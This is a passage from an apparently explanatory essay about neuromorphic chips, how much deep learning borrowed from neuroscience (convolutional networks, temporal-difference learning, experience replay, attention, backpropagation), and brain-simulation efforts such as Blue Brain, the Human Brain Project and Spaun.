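The writing test makes the H100 look much worse than it is. A 370-million-parameter model takes up about 0.74 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers, and the H100 can read that much from memory more than 4,000 times a second. Speeds of 13 or 22 tokens a second therefore mostly reflect software delays, not the limits of the chip. Abreu and colleagues also tested only one user at a time, while companies run graphics chips with many users at once, so that each weight fetched from memory is used for all of them. The Jetson is a fairer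 comparison, since such devices are used to serve one person at a time.

The comparison favoured Loihi 2 in other ways. The layers that convert tokens to numbers and back were not on the chips, and would have needed about seven more chips. The multiplication-free model averaged 39.6% on six language tests, compared with 51.1% for Qwen2, though Abreu and colleagues thought better training would close much of that gap. They had also estimated from a single chip that writing a token would take 0.059 joules, but the real 24-chip system used almost seven times as much.

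### Why these chips have had a small part in AI

No company has trained a leading AI model on neuromorphic chips, partly because spiking networks are hard to train. Backpropagation relies on the output changing slightly when a weight does, but a slight change to a spiking neuron's weights usually has no effect unless it causes or prevents a spike. Researchers get around this by treating the threshold as a smooth curve during training, but they normally do that training on graphics chips. Nobody has trained a competitive large language model with local learning rules alone.

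Software is another obstacle. Programmers have had Nvidia's tools for general computing on graphics chips since 2007, and most AI software relies on them. Abreu and colleagues had to write low-level code for Loihi 2's neurons and replace standard functions with whole-number approximations. Even adding up the values in a layer required special neurons, because each ordinary neuron can access only its own state.

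The largest obstacle for these chips is probably that modern AI consists mostly of dense matrix arithmetic, in which few of the numbers are zero. About 35% of the weights in the Loihi 2 model were zero, and skipping them saved energy but not memory, because a list of the non-zero weights and their positions would have taken about 7.5 times as much space as the full matrix. Graphics chips now also use low-precision numbers and can skip some zeros, so they already have part of the advantage.

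This does not prove that dense arithmetic is the better way to build AI, because researchers chose methods, including the transformer, that ran well on the chips they had. If neuromorphic chips had been cheap and easy to program in 2012, the field might have developed other methods. But AI progress did not need neuromorphic chips, and there is little sign that it would have been slower if nobody had built them.

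### The argument from rising energy costs

Supporters expect AI's growing use of electricity to change this. Mike Davies, who directs Intel's neuromorphic laboratory, said in *Intel Aims for Efficient Brain-Scale Neuromorphic AI Research* that the computing cost of AI models was rising at "unsustainable rates". DeBole and colleagues cited projections that AI data centres would use at least 10% of all electricity by 2030. That seems too high for the world as a whole, since the International Energy Agency forecast in 2025 that data centres of every kind would use about 3%.

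Lower electricity bills give data centre companies little reason to switch to chips modelled on neurons, because power is a small part of what an H100 costs them. A chip that used no electricity would save them only about as much as a 10% discount on the hardware. The case for switching is stronger where power is limited. A company that cannot get a larger grid connection can add computing only by doing more with each watt, and a drone or hearing aid has to run on its battery.

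The newest large investment is in Sparxity, a Dresden company that began in 2021 as SpiNNcloud. Its first product used SpiNNaker2, the successor to a Manchester machine for simulating brain tissue. *Dresden AI chipmaker Sparxity closes Series A, taking funding to $90M* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has made more than 70,000 chips and has over 30 customers. In October 2026 it installed a system worth several million dollars at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany. Its total funding of $90 million is less than Anthropic spent on computing in an average day that autumn quarter.

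Sparxity changed its name that same month to reflect a new focus on "dynamic sparsity", which means skipping the parts of an AI model that a particular request does not need. It says that its systems use 18 times less energy on certain machine-learning work and that it aims to run very sparse models up to 44 times faster. Like IBM with NorthPole, it is now designing chips around the models that AI companies already use, many of which leave most of their weights unused for any one token.

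## What deep learning took from brain science

Neuroscience can supply ideas for AI programs as well as for chips, but researchers disagree about how much it has contributed. They disagree mostly about deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, which has produced nearly all the leading AI systems since 2012.

Zador, Escola and colleagues (2023), in *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, called neuroscience an "essential driver" of progress in AI. The 27 authors include Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2017) had made a similar case from DeepMind in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence*. Gershman (2024), in *What have we learned about artificial intelligence from studying the brain?*, disagreed, concluding that the brain had loosely inspired AI researchers but that most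 of the borrowing had been by neuroscience from AI.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as neuroscience. Hassabis and colleagues include psychology and all research on the behaviour that brains produce. Gershman treats biology separately. An idea that came from watching animals learn, without examining their brains, therefore supports their case more than it weakens his.

Both sides agree that deep learning took the artificial neuron from brain science, but they disagree about what it took later. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simplified neurons could compute logical functions, and in 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described a network that learned from its mistakes. Modern networks still consist of such units, an approach that the computer scientist Shimon Ullman called "highly reductionist" as a model of the cortex's circuits.

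### From the cat's visual cortex to AlexNet

In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel reported recordings from single cells in the visual cortex of cats. Some of the cells, which they called simple cells, responded to light in one small part of the visual field. Light in a neighbouring strip often inhibited the cell, so many simple cells responded best to a bar or an edge at a particular angle. In 1962 they described complex cells, which respond to a bar at the right angle anywhere in a somewhat larger area. They suggested that each complex cell receives signals from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions.

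Kunihiko Fukushima, an engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this suggestion into a program in 1980. His neocognitron alternated two kinds of layer. Units in the first kind detected a pattern at each position, and units in the second responded if any of a group of neighbouring detectors did. After several pairs of layers, a unit could recognise a whole digit even if it was off-centre. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a similar network by backpropagation to read handwritten postcodes.

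LeCun's design is a convolutional network. A small grid of weights, called a filter, slides across the image, and at each position (*i*, *j*) the network computes

*y(i, j) = f(b + Σₘ Σₙ w(m, n) x(i+m, j+n))*

where *x* is the image, *w* is the filter, *b* is an adjustable constant and *f* is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The filter stays the same at every position. A filter of 5 by 5 pixels fits into a 28-by-28 image in 24 × 24 = 576 positions, so it produces 576 outputs from only 25 weights. With separate weights at each position, the layer would need 14,400. If every output also depended on every pixel, it would need about 450,000. Fewer weights mean that the network can learn from fewer examples. A pooling layer often follows, which might keep only the largest output in each 2-by-2 block, so that a small shift of the image changes little.

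AlexNet, the Toronto network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, had five convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. With five guesses per picture, it missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

Hassabis and colleagues present convolutional networks as a direct result of research on the cat's visual system. Gershman agrees that the visual system inspired these networks, but he found that Hubel and Wiesel's 1959 paper contradicts their central assumption. If one filter works everywhere, the cells in a layer should be shifted copies of one another, but Hubel and Wiesel's simple cells varied. The areas they responded to ranged from 4 to 10 degrees across, and some had an inhibiting strip on only one side. Thirty-six responded to only one eye, while nine responded to either. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel also showed that these areas get larger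 away from the centre of gaze. A network that copied the cortex faithfully would have lost the saving in weights that made convolutional networks practical.

That is a good argument against the claim that engineers copied the design from the brain. It is a weaker argument that they would have reached the design without neuroscience, because Fukushima took the stacked layers, local detectors and pooling from Hubel and Wiesel, which LeCun could then build on. But weight sharing has an obvious engineering motive. In the late 1980s, Alex Waibel and colleagues used it for speech, applying the same weights at every moment of a recording because a sound is the same whenever it occurs.

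AlexNet's designers also borrowed from the brain by making strongly active units suppress their neighbours, as real neurons do. They reported that this reduced the error by 1.2 percentage points. Two years later Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman at Oxford found that it did not help their deeper network, and the technique soon went out of use. Hassabis and colleagues also trace dropout, in which a program switches off random units during training, to the randomness with which neurons fire. In 2014 Hinton and his co-authors instead compared dropout to sexual reproduction, which forces each gene to work well alongside many others.

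Researchers have since debated how much the built-in structure matters. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that methods that exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods with human knowledge built in. He wrote that modern vision networks had discarded all such knowledge except convolution and a few invariances. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had designed those invariances too, and that making a network learn them would increase the computation required by many orders of magnitude.

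In 2020 Google researchers tried a network with very little of this structure. It did slightly worse than comparable convolutional networks when they trained it on 1.3 million images, and better when they used 300 million. Any shortcut the cat's cortex gave AI therefore mattered most early on, when data and computing power were scarce. Brooks was right about those conditions, which still held in 2012, and Sutton was right about what happens as data and computing power grow.

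### Reward learning and dopamine

Reinforcement learning trains a program through rewards instead of correct answers. One of its basic methods, temporal-difference learning, came from people trying to explain how animals learn.

In a conditioning experiment, an animal hears a tone or sees a light before it gets food and learns to expect the food. In 1972 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn in proportion to their surprise. If *V* is the reward an animal predicts and *r* is the reward it gets, then *V* changes by a fraction *α* of the difference, *r − V*. The rule treats each trial as a whole, so it cannot explain second-order conditioning. In second-order conditioning, an animal first learns that a light means food, then starts to respond to a tone that is played before the light, even though food never follows the tone.

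Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, computer scientists at the University of Massachusetts, worked on this problem from the late 1970s. In temporal-difference learning, a program does not wait for the final outcome. It corrects each prediction by using the next one:

*δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)*

*V(now) ← V(now) + αδ*

Here *δ* is the prediction error, and *γ* is a number up to 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose a tone comes before a light, which comes before food worth 1. If both predictions start at zero, with *α* = 0.5 and *γ* = 1, learning goes like this:

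| Trial | Error when the light follows the tone | New value of the tone | Error when the food follows the light | New value of the light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.94 |

The light gains value first, and the tone then gains value from the light. After many trials both values approach 1, and the food causes no error because the animal fully expects it. If the food then fails to arrive, the error is 0 − 1 = −1. The rule also explains second-order conditioning. When a light already worth 1 follows a new tone, the error is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, so the tone gains value without any food.

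Hassabis and colleagues say that this method's development was inseparable from research on conditioning. Gershman compared two of Sutton and Barto's publications on the subject, from 1981 and 1990. Both used largely the same experimental results, but only the later one contained the temporal-difference rule. If the animal data had been enough to suggest the rule, he argues, Sutton and Barto would have found it in 1981. They found it by working out what problem a learning machine has to solve, and the rule then turned out to explain the animal data.

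This shows only that the data were not enough, not that Sutton and Barto could have done without them. Better evidence for the latter comes from people who reached similar rules by other routes. In 1959 Arthur Samuel of IBM described a draughts program that adjusted its score for a position to agree with its score for positions a few moves later. Ian Witten published a version of the temporal-difference rule in 1977 for controlling machines. Neither needed experiments on animals, although Sutton and Barto were the ones who explained why such rules work and made them the basis of a field.

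The evidence from the brain came last, in the 1990s, when Wolfram Schultz recorded from neurons in monkeys that release dopamine, a chemical messenger. These neurons fired when a monkey got unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, they fired at the signal instead of the juice. If Schultz withheld the juice, they briefly stopped firing at the moment it was due. Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out in 1997 that this pattern closely matches *δ*. In 2013 researchers showed that artificially activating these neurons in rats at the time of a reward made the rats learn about a signal they would otherwise have ignored.

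Some neuroscientists still dispute that dopamine carries a temporal-difference error. In 2022 a group in San Francisco argued that dopamine is involved in working backwards from a reward to its likely causes. But even if dopamine does carry this error, the theory came to neuroscience from AI. Sutton had published the general method in 1988, nine years before the paper on dopamine. Zador and colleagues write that insights into both animal behaviour and neural activity directly inspired reinforcement learning, but their claim is much stronger for behaviour than for neural activity.

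In 2017, DeepMind researchers improved a game-playing program by having it predict the whole range of possible rewards instead of the average. Three years later, they and neuroscientists at Harvard reported that some dopamine neurons in mice behave as if they expect larger rewards than others do, a difference that a system would need in order to learn a range of outcomes.

Temporal-difference learning contributed to expert programs for backgammon and Go, but its role in language models is less certain. To train its R1 model to reason, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a form of reinforcement learning that compares several complete answers to the same question and does not learn to predict rewards along the way.

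### Experience replay

In 2015 DeepMind published a program, the deep Q-network, that learned to play 49 Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. It estimated how much future reward each joystick movement would bring, using a convolutional network and a form of temporal-difference learning. But successive frames of a game look almost the same, and a network that trains on them in order tends to overwrite what it learned earlier. DeepMind prevented this with experience replay:

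1. The program stores each step of play as a record of the screen, the movement, the reward and the next screen. It keeps the latest million.
2. At regular intervals, it draws 32 records at random.
3. For each one, it compares its estimate for the movement with the reward plus its best estimate for the next screen.
4. Backpropagation adjusts the weights to reduce the differences.

Replay made an enormous difference. With it, the program scored 317 points at Breakout in DeepMind's tests, and without it, 10.

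Hassabis and colleagues say that theories of memory directly inspired this method. In one such theory, the hippocampus records an event after a single exposure and later replays it, often during sleep, so that the cortex can absorb it gradually alongside older memories. Recordings from rats support the idea that replay occurs. When a rat runs along a track, cells in its hippocampus fire in sequence, and they fire in a similar sequence afterwards while it rests.

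DeepMind's 2015 paper calls experience replay biologically inspired, and the analogy probably encouraged the team, since Hassabis had studied the hippocampus for his doctorate. But the method was already more than twenty years old. Long-Ji Lin, a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced and named it in 1992 as a way to learn more from each experience when experiences were hard to obtain. The theory of the hippocampus and cortex appeared in full three years later. It was partly an attempt to explain how the brain avoids the forgetting observed in artificial networks, as Hassabis and colleagues note, so AI research had influenced the theory from the start.

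The resemblance is also fairly loose. A rat's hippocampus replays ordered sequences, while DeepMind's program drew unconnected moments to break up their order. DeepMind would probably have lost very little without the example of the hippocampus, because it soon found another way to give the network varied experience. In 2016 it replaced the stored memories with many copies of the program playing at the same time, and this version beat earlier results on Atari in half the training time.

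In 2017 DeepMind borrowed more directly from neuroscience. Experiments on mice had suggested that the brain protects old skills by making some strengthened synapses harder to change. DeepMind's "elastic weight consolidation" similarly holds each weight in a network near its old value, with a force proportional to the weight's importance for earlier tasks. The method let one network learn several Atari games in succession, but it has not become a standard part of training large language models.

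### Attention and the transformer

In psychology, attention means selecting some information for processing at the expense of the rest. Some AI researchers copied this quite literally. In 2014 a DeepMind team built a network that processed an image through a series of small "glimpses" and selected the location of each next glimpse, much as people move their eyes. It could ignore clutter, and larger images did not require a larger network.

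Transformers use a different mechanism. For each token in a text, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It then compares the query *q* of one token with the key *kⱼ* of every token it can draw on, and uses the results to mix their values:

*output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ*, where *aⱼ* is proportional to exp(*q·kⱼ/√d*)

The weights *aⱼ* add up to 1, and *d* is the length of each key. If two tokens get scores of 2 and 0 before the exponential, the first receives about 88% of the weight and the second 12%. The model computes the weights for every token at the same time, so no single spotlight moves across the text. A brain needs attention because it cannot process everything at once, whereas a transformer compares every pair of tokens, which takes a lot of computing power.

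The attention mechanism came from machine translation. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Bengio were working with networks that compressed a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it, which worked badly for long sentences. They let the network use the original words during translation instead. In an email that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published ten years later, Bahdanau recalled that the idea came partly from translation exercises at school, when his gaze moved back and forth between two texts. He also said that Bengio suggested the word "attention" near the end of the project. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer cites no neuroscience.

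Even supporters of neuroscience such as Zador and colleagues write only that attention in the brain "loosely inspired" these networks. *The Incomplete Bridge* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to psychologists' research on selective attention in the 1950s and 1960s, but also gives "attention" as an example of a word that means different things in the two fields. Bahdanau's account suggests that introspection contributed more to the idea than any experiment did.

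In 2020 a group in Austria showed that the transformer's attention formula is equivalent to one step of recall in a modern version of the Hopfield network, a memory model the physicist John Hopfield proposed in 1982. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, thinks neuroscientists should investigate whether the brain uses the principles behind generative AI, including attention.

### Backpropagation and the brain

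Backpropagation is the hardest case for anyone who credits neuroscience with deep learning, because neuroscientists were among its strongest critics. For a unit in a middle layer, the program calculates the unit's share of the final error as

*eⱼ = f′(zⱼ) Σₖ wⱼₖeₖ*

where *eₖ* is the error of each unit that unit *j* feeds into, *wⱼₖ* is the weight of the connection, and *f′(zⱼ)* measures how strongly unit *j* responds to a small change in its input. Suppose unit *j* feeds two others through weights of 0.5 and −2, their errors are 0.2 and 0.1, and *f′* is 1. Its own error is then 0.5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.1. The program changes each of the unit's incoming weights in proportion to this number and to the input that arrived there.

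Stephen Grossberg in 1987 and Francis Crick in 1989 pointed out a serious problem with backpropagation as a theory of the brain. The calculation reuses the weights 0.5 and −2 in reverse. Synapses mostly carry signals in one direction, and a neuron has no known way to read the strengths of the synapses it forms on other cells. If separate connections carried the errors back, their strengths would somehow have to stay equal to those of the forward connections.

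There were other objections. Errors can be negative, but a neuron cannot send a negative spike. A computer also finishes its forward calculation and stores the result before running backwards, but the brain has no obvious pause in which to do this. For sequences such as speech, the program has to keep a record of every earlier step. Most of the brain's learning also happens without a teacher to provide the right answer, which was one of Bostrom's doubts about the method too.

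Neuroscientists and AI researchers have since looked for ways around these problems. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the reversed weights with fixed random numbers. The network still learned, because its forward weights gradually came to roughly align with the random ones. This worked for handwritten digits, but a 2018 study he co-wrote found that it did far worse than backpropagation on the large set of photographs used for the 2012 contest. The following year, he and others nearly closed the gap by letting the backward connections learn too.

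A second approach uses predictive coding, the theory that each layer of the brain predicts the activity of another and passes on only the prediction errors. In 2017, James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz at Oxford showed that a predictive coding network can approximate backpropagation's weight changes using only information available at each synapse.

Other proposals depend on the shape of the cortex's main neurons, which receive many of their feedback signals on branches far from the cell body. Feedback there could guide changes in a neuron without interfering with its current signalling. At MIT, Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and colleagues tested this by letting mice control a picture on a screen with the activity of eight to ten chosen neurons. Some of these neurons moved the picture towards the target and others moved it away. In a 2023 preprint, the researchers reported that signals in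 the distant branches differed between the two groups, as expected if each neuron received its own teaching signal. The result supports the idea that the cortex can direct separate neurons to change in different directions, as backpropagation does, but it does not establish that the cortex calculates those directions in the same way.

None of this research contributed to the discovery of backpropagation. Control engineers used similar mathematics in the early 1960s to plan flight paths, and Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the general method in 1970 without mentioning neural networks. Hassabis and colleagues are more convincing when they say that neuroscientists and cognitive scientists were the first to appreciate what backpropagation meant for intelligence. David Rumelhart, a psychologist, worked with Hinton and Ronald Williams on the 1986 paper that made the method popular.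 But Rumelhart and his colleagues had to disregard much of what biologists then believed about real neurons. Insisting on biological realism would have led AI researchers to reject the method that now trains nearly every modern network.

### How much AI would have missed

Gershman argues that ideas tend to flow from engineering to biology because neuroscientists cannot tell from a recording what a neuron is computing unless they already have a theory of what to look for. Those theories often come from other fields. For example, neuroscientists took ideas about efficient coding from information theory and ideas about memory from statistical physics. AI researchers face the same problem when they look to the brain, since they need some idea of the computation before they can tell which details to copy.

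Citation counts give some support to the view that deep learning has taken little from brain science, at least in recent decades. Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, found that modern AI papers cite mathematics and computer science most strongly. A summary of their work, *evolution of AI*, describes a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". According to the blog New Savanna (2024), their chart shows AI's citations of psychology peaking in the mid-1960s and falling until 1990. Jiang and colleagues examined 3,962 papers on language models from leading AI venues between 2023 and 2025 and found that only 1,006, about a quarter, cited any work in psychology.

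But these counts are a poor measure of influence. They mostly concern psychology, and Jiang and colleagues left out any work that their database also classed as computer science. Researchers also rarely cite the origin of a well-known idea, so a paper that uses a convolutional network may not cite the research on cats' vision that inspired it. The neocognitron, the temporal-difference rule and the revival of backpropagation all date from the period of decline before 1990, when a small group was doing the borrowing that later mattered most even as the total for the whole field fell.

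In the other direction, Fontaine (2024) found that since the 1990s, technical disciplines have become the main influence on AI research within neuroscience. Saxe, Nelli and Summerfield (2020) describe a "minor revolution" in neuroscience, with researchers trying out deep networks as theories of perception, thought and action.

In his essay, Sutton criticizes building AI systems around what people believe about their own thinking, such as a chess player's strategies. The essay never mentions neuroscience, though people often cite it against the field. A general learning rule found in the brain would satisfy him, and his own work on conditioning was an attempt to find one.

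Brain science may have contributed most by giving a few researchers confidence in neural networks. In the 1990s and 2000s, most machine learning researchers preferred methods that were easier to train and had better mathematical guarantees. Hinton, LeCun and Bengio continued with neural networks, and from 2004 a Canadian research programme on neural computation supported them. Hinton had studied psychology and argued that large networks of simple units must be able to learn difficult things because the brain does. That argument required almost no detailed neuroscience, but without it fewer people would have been ready to try a large network when graphics chips became fast enough.

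Someone would probably have tried deep learning anyway, since the methods, images and chips were all available by 2012. A reasonable guess is that without neuroscience it would have arrived some years later, mostly because researchers would have needed time to come up with convolution and the artificial neuron on their own. Zador and colleagues, who want much more investment in the field, concede that the neuroscience findings that still guide AI are often decades old.

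## The Blue Brain and Human Brain projects

If researchers could simulate brain tissue in enough detail, they might get intelligent behaviour without first working out which principles produce it. The neuroscientist Henry Markram pursued this hope at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, where he started the Blue Brain Project in 2005 with an IBM supercomputer.

Markram had spent the previous ten years cataloguing the neurons in a small part of the rat's cortex and their connections. Blue Brain's first goal, which Bostrom mentioned in his 2005 postscript, was to simulate one column of that tissue within two to three years. A column is a cylinder of cortex about half a millimetre wide and two millimetres deep, containing about 10,000 neurons.

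### Simple and detailed neuron models

How much computing a simulation needs depends mostly on how the modellers represent each neuron and synapse. The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which many neuromorphic chips use, treats the whole cell as a single point with one voltage. Between spikes, that voltage, *V*, follows

*τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + RI*

where *V₀* is the resting voltage, *I* is the input current, *R* is the resistance of the cell's membrane, and *τ* is the time the charge takes to leak away. A spike at the threshold resets *V* to *V₀*.

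Suppose *τ* is 20 milliseconds and the threshold is 15 millivolts above rest. A steady current that would eventually raise the voltage by 20 millivolts brings it to the threshold after 20 × ln 4, or about 28 milliseconds, so the neuron spikes about 36 times a second. A current that would raise it by only 14 millivolts never causes a spike. Neuromorphic chips calculate the same thing in small steps. With steps of one millisecond, about 95% of the charge remains after each step, so *λ* in the formula for those chips is about 0.95.

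Zanichelli and colleagues report that a computer needs only about 4 to 40 operations to simulate one millisecond of such a neuron's activity. But the model has no branches, so it cannot show how the effect of a signal depends on where on the neuron it arrives. It also cannot produce the bursts of spikes that some real neurons produce.

Blue Brain used a much more detailed model, which modellers build like this:

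1. A technician fills a neuron with dye and traces its branches in three dimensions.
2. A program cuts the branches into hundreds of short pieces called compartments, each with its own voltage.
3. The modeller gives each compartment a mixture of ion channels, the pores that let charged atoms such as sodium and potassium through the membrane.
4. A computer updates every voltage at least 10,000 times per simulated second.

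The voltage in compartment *j* follows

*C dVⱼ/dt = Σₖ gₖpₖ(Eₖ − Vⱼ) + Σₙ Gₙ(Vₙ − Vⱼ) + S*

*C* is the membrane's capacity to store charge. The first sum covers the types of channel. For each type, *gₖ* is the conductance with every channel open, *pₖ* is the fraction that are open, and *Eₖ* is the voltage at which the current stops. The second sum is the current from neighbouring compartments, and *S* is the current from synapses.

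In 1952, Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used experiments on a squid's nerve fibre to work out equations for the fraction of ion channels that are open. When the voltage rises, sodium channels open and let in positive charge, which raises the voltage further. Then the sodium channels close, slower potassium channels open, and the voltage falls. The equations therefore produce the spike, which a programmer has to add as a rule in the simple model.

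This realism requires a lot of computation. One compartment takes from a few hundred to more than a thousand operations per millisecond, and a neuron has hundreds of compartments. The model also needs many numbers that nobody can measure directly, such as the density of each channel on each branch. Blue Brain's modellers had a program try many combinations and keep those that produced spikes resembling recordings from real cells. Very different combinations can produce similar spikes, so a good match does not prove that the numbers are right.

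### From one column to a piece of rat cortex

Blue Brain had simulated a column of 10,000 neurons by 2008, roughly on schedule. In July 2009 Markram told a TED conference in Oxford that an artificial human brain was possible and that "we can do it in 10 years". *Artificial brain '10 years away'* (Fildes) also quotes his promise to send a hologram to talk at TED if the project succeeded. The project later planned to simulate a rat brain of 100 million cells by 2014 and a human brain, equivalent to a thousand rat brains, by 2023.

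The main result came in 2015, when Markram and more than 80 co-authors published a reconstruction of about a third of a cubic millimetre of cortex from a two-week-old rat. *In silico voltage-sensitive dye imaging reveals the emergent dynamics of cortical populations*, a later study using the same model, gives its size as 31,346 neurons, about 8 million connections and about 37 million synapses. By 2015, six of the ten years Markram had allowed had passed, and the model had one neuron for every 2.7 million in a human brain.

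Nobody had mapped the wiring of this tissue, so the team had to infer it. The cells belonged to 55 types by shape, which allows 3,025 pairings of sending and receiving types, and experimenters had measured only a small fraction of these. *Impact of higher order network structure on emergent cortical activity* describes how a program inferred the rest. It placed copies of traced neurons in the simulated volume and found where one cell's output fibre came close to another cell's branches. This gave far too many contacts, so the program removed some until the number of synapses per connection and their spacing along the fibres matched biological measurements.

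The result was a plausible circuit rather than a copy of any particular rat's. It also had only about 1,200 synapses per neuron, several times fewer than real cortical neurons have, because many of a neuron's inputs come from outside such a small volume.

The simulation reproduced some behaviour of living tissue that its makers had not deliberately built in. When they changed the simulated calcium level, the neurons switched between firing together and firing independently. Some neurons fired closely in step with the whole population while others fired regardless of it, as experimenters had found in living animals. These are successes for a model that the team built mainly from measurements of separate cells.

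The model had no body, no task and no long-term learning. It also lacked glia, blood vessels and most of the chemicals that adjust how neurons respond. Researchers could use it to study how cortical circuits produce patterns of activity, but not how a brain solves a problem.

Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, describe activity in a later version with 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The timing of its response to simulated whisker movements was within milliseconds of that recorded in real animals. The researchers also recreated five laboratory experiments, but had used two of them to calibrate the model. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that whisker movements mainly activate a part of the cortex that the model does not represent. Some of the data came from mice or adult rats, because nobody had the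 equivalent measurements for young rats. Blue Brain ended in 2024 without having modeled a whole rat brain.

### The Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission chose Markram's Human Brain Project, a larger effort than Blue Brain, for one of two grants of up to a billion euros. Markram said the project could simulate a human brain at the level of cells within a decade. National Geographic's *Will We Ever… Simulate the Brain?* describes many neuroscientists as "in an uproar" over the idea and its budget.

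Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that in 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how brains perceive, remember and decide. A network of 18 laboratories left the project. More than 150 scientists then signed an open letter to the Commission, and hundreds more added their names later. They wrote that the project was badly managed and had partly gone off course scientifically.

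A mediation committee of independent specialists, led by Wolfgang Marquardt of the Jülich research centre in Germany, reviewed the dispute. It recommended that the project state its goals more clearly and bring cognitive neuroscience back into the core programme. In February 2015 the directors voted to replace the three-person executive committee with a larger board. Markram later said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

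The critics were right about the timetable. The project ended in September 2023 without simulating a human brain in the way Markram had promised. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the project, doubted that it would have received its funding without such an ambitious goal.

The Human Brain Project spent €607 million, including €406 million from the EU. Its *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* counts 155 institutions and 3,137 publications. The results include an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a model of part of the hippocampus with around 5 million neurons. Researchers also built simplified models of individual patients' brains to help surgeons find where epileptic seizures begin, and tested these models in a trial that recruited 356 people at 11 French hospitals. The data and software are available through the online service EBRAINS.

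An independent panel assessed the project for the Commission in 2024 and came to "a strongly positive conclusion", according to EBRAINS's *Independent expert report*. But Yves Frégnac, a neuroscientist and former member of the project, said, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." Both judgements are reasonable, since the project gave neuroscientists useful tools but did not join its results into one working model.

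### Spaun, a model that performs tasks

Chris Eliasmith's group at the University of Waterloo in Canada took nearly the opposite approach. In 2012 it presented Spaun, a model with 2.5 million leaky integrate-and-fire neurons arranged into parts that correspond to regions of the human brain. Spaun took images of handwritten digits and symbols as input and wrote its answers with a simulated arm. It could do eight tasks, including copying a digit, recalling a list, counting, and completing a pattern like those in intelligence tests. A symbol at the start of each problem indicated which task to do, and Spaun could switch between tasks without modification.

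Eliasmith's group decided what each part of Spaun should compute and then calculated the connections that would do it:

1. A group of neurons represents a list of numbers, *x*. Each neuron responds most strongly to one pattern of numbers, *eᵢ*, so it fires at a rate *aᵢ = G(αᵢ eᵢ·x + bᵢ)*. *G* is the neuron's response to current, *αᵢ* is its sensitivity and *bᵢ* is a constant background current.
2. A weighted sum of the firing rates approximately recovers the numbers: *x ≈ Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ*. A program finds the weights *dᵢ* that make the error smallest.
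3. If the next group should receive some function of *x*, such as its square, the program finds weights that approximate the function instead. The synapse from neuron *i* to neuron *j* then gets the strength *αⱼ eⱼ·dᵢ*.

Spaun made some of the same mistakes as people, such as remembering the middle items in a list less well than the first and last. But its designers had built in most of its abilities, and it could not learn an entirely new task. Part of its visual system relied on a method that Hinton and other AI researchers had developed for training neural networks.

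Spaun had about 80 times as many neurons as Markram's 2015 reconstruction, but its neurons were far simpler. It shows that a modest number of simple neurons can perform varied tasks if the designers know what each part should compute. Blue Brain had no comparable theory of what its circuit was for, and adding biological detail did not produce one.

### Simulations as large as a human brain

The number of neurons in a simulation is a poor measure of its realism. In 2009 Modha's team at IBM announced a simulation on the scale of a cat's cortex. Markram wrote to IBM calling the claim a hoax, because the simulated cells were points without branches or realistic ion channels.

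Later simulations have also had to trade size against detail. The figures below for IBM's simulation and the K computer come from *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), which presents a whole-human-brain simulation by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the cerebellum model and the Fudan team's results.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Type of neuron | Slower than real time |
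|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat-scale cortex, IBM, 2009 | 1.6 billion | 0.9 trillion | Point | 643 times, at one spike per second |
| Test network, K computer, 2014 | 1.9 billion | 11 trillion | Point | 2,482 times |
| Human-scale cerebellum, K computer, 2021 | 68 billion | 5.4 trillion | Point | 578 times |
| Human-scale brain, Fudan, 2023 | 86 billion | 48 trillion | Point | 65 to 119 times |
| Mouse cortex, Fugaku, 2025 | 9 million | 26 billion | Hundreds of compartments | Up to 32 times |

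The mouse simulation is the closest to what Markram had in mind. The University of Electro-Communications' *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (2025) explains that Japanese researchers ran it with the Allen Institute, a Seattle research centre that supplied data on cells and connections. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute told GeekWire that very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time, even when they are much smaller than this one. He thought Fugaku could hold a simulated monkey brain of 6 billion neurons.

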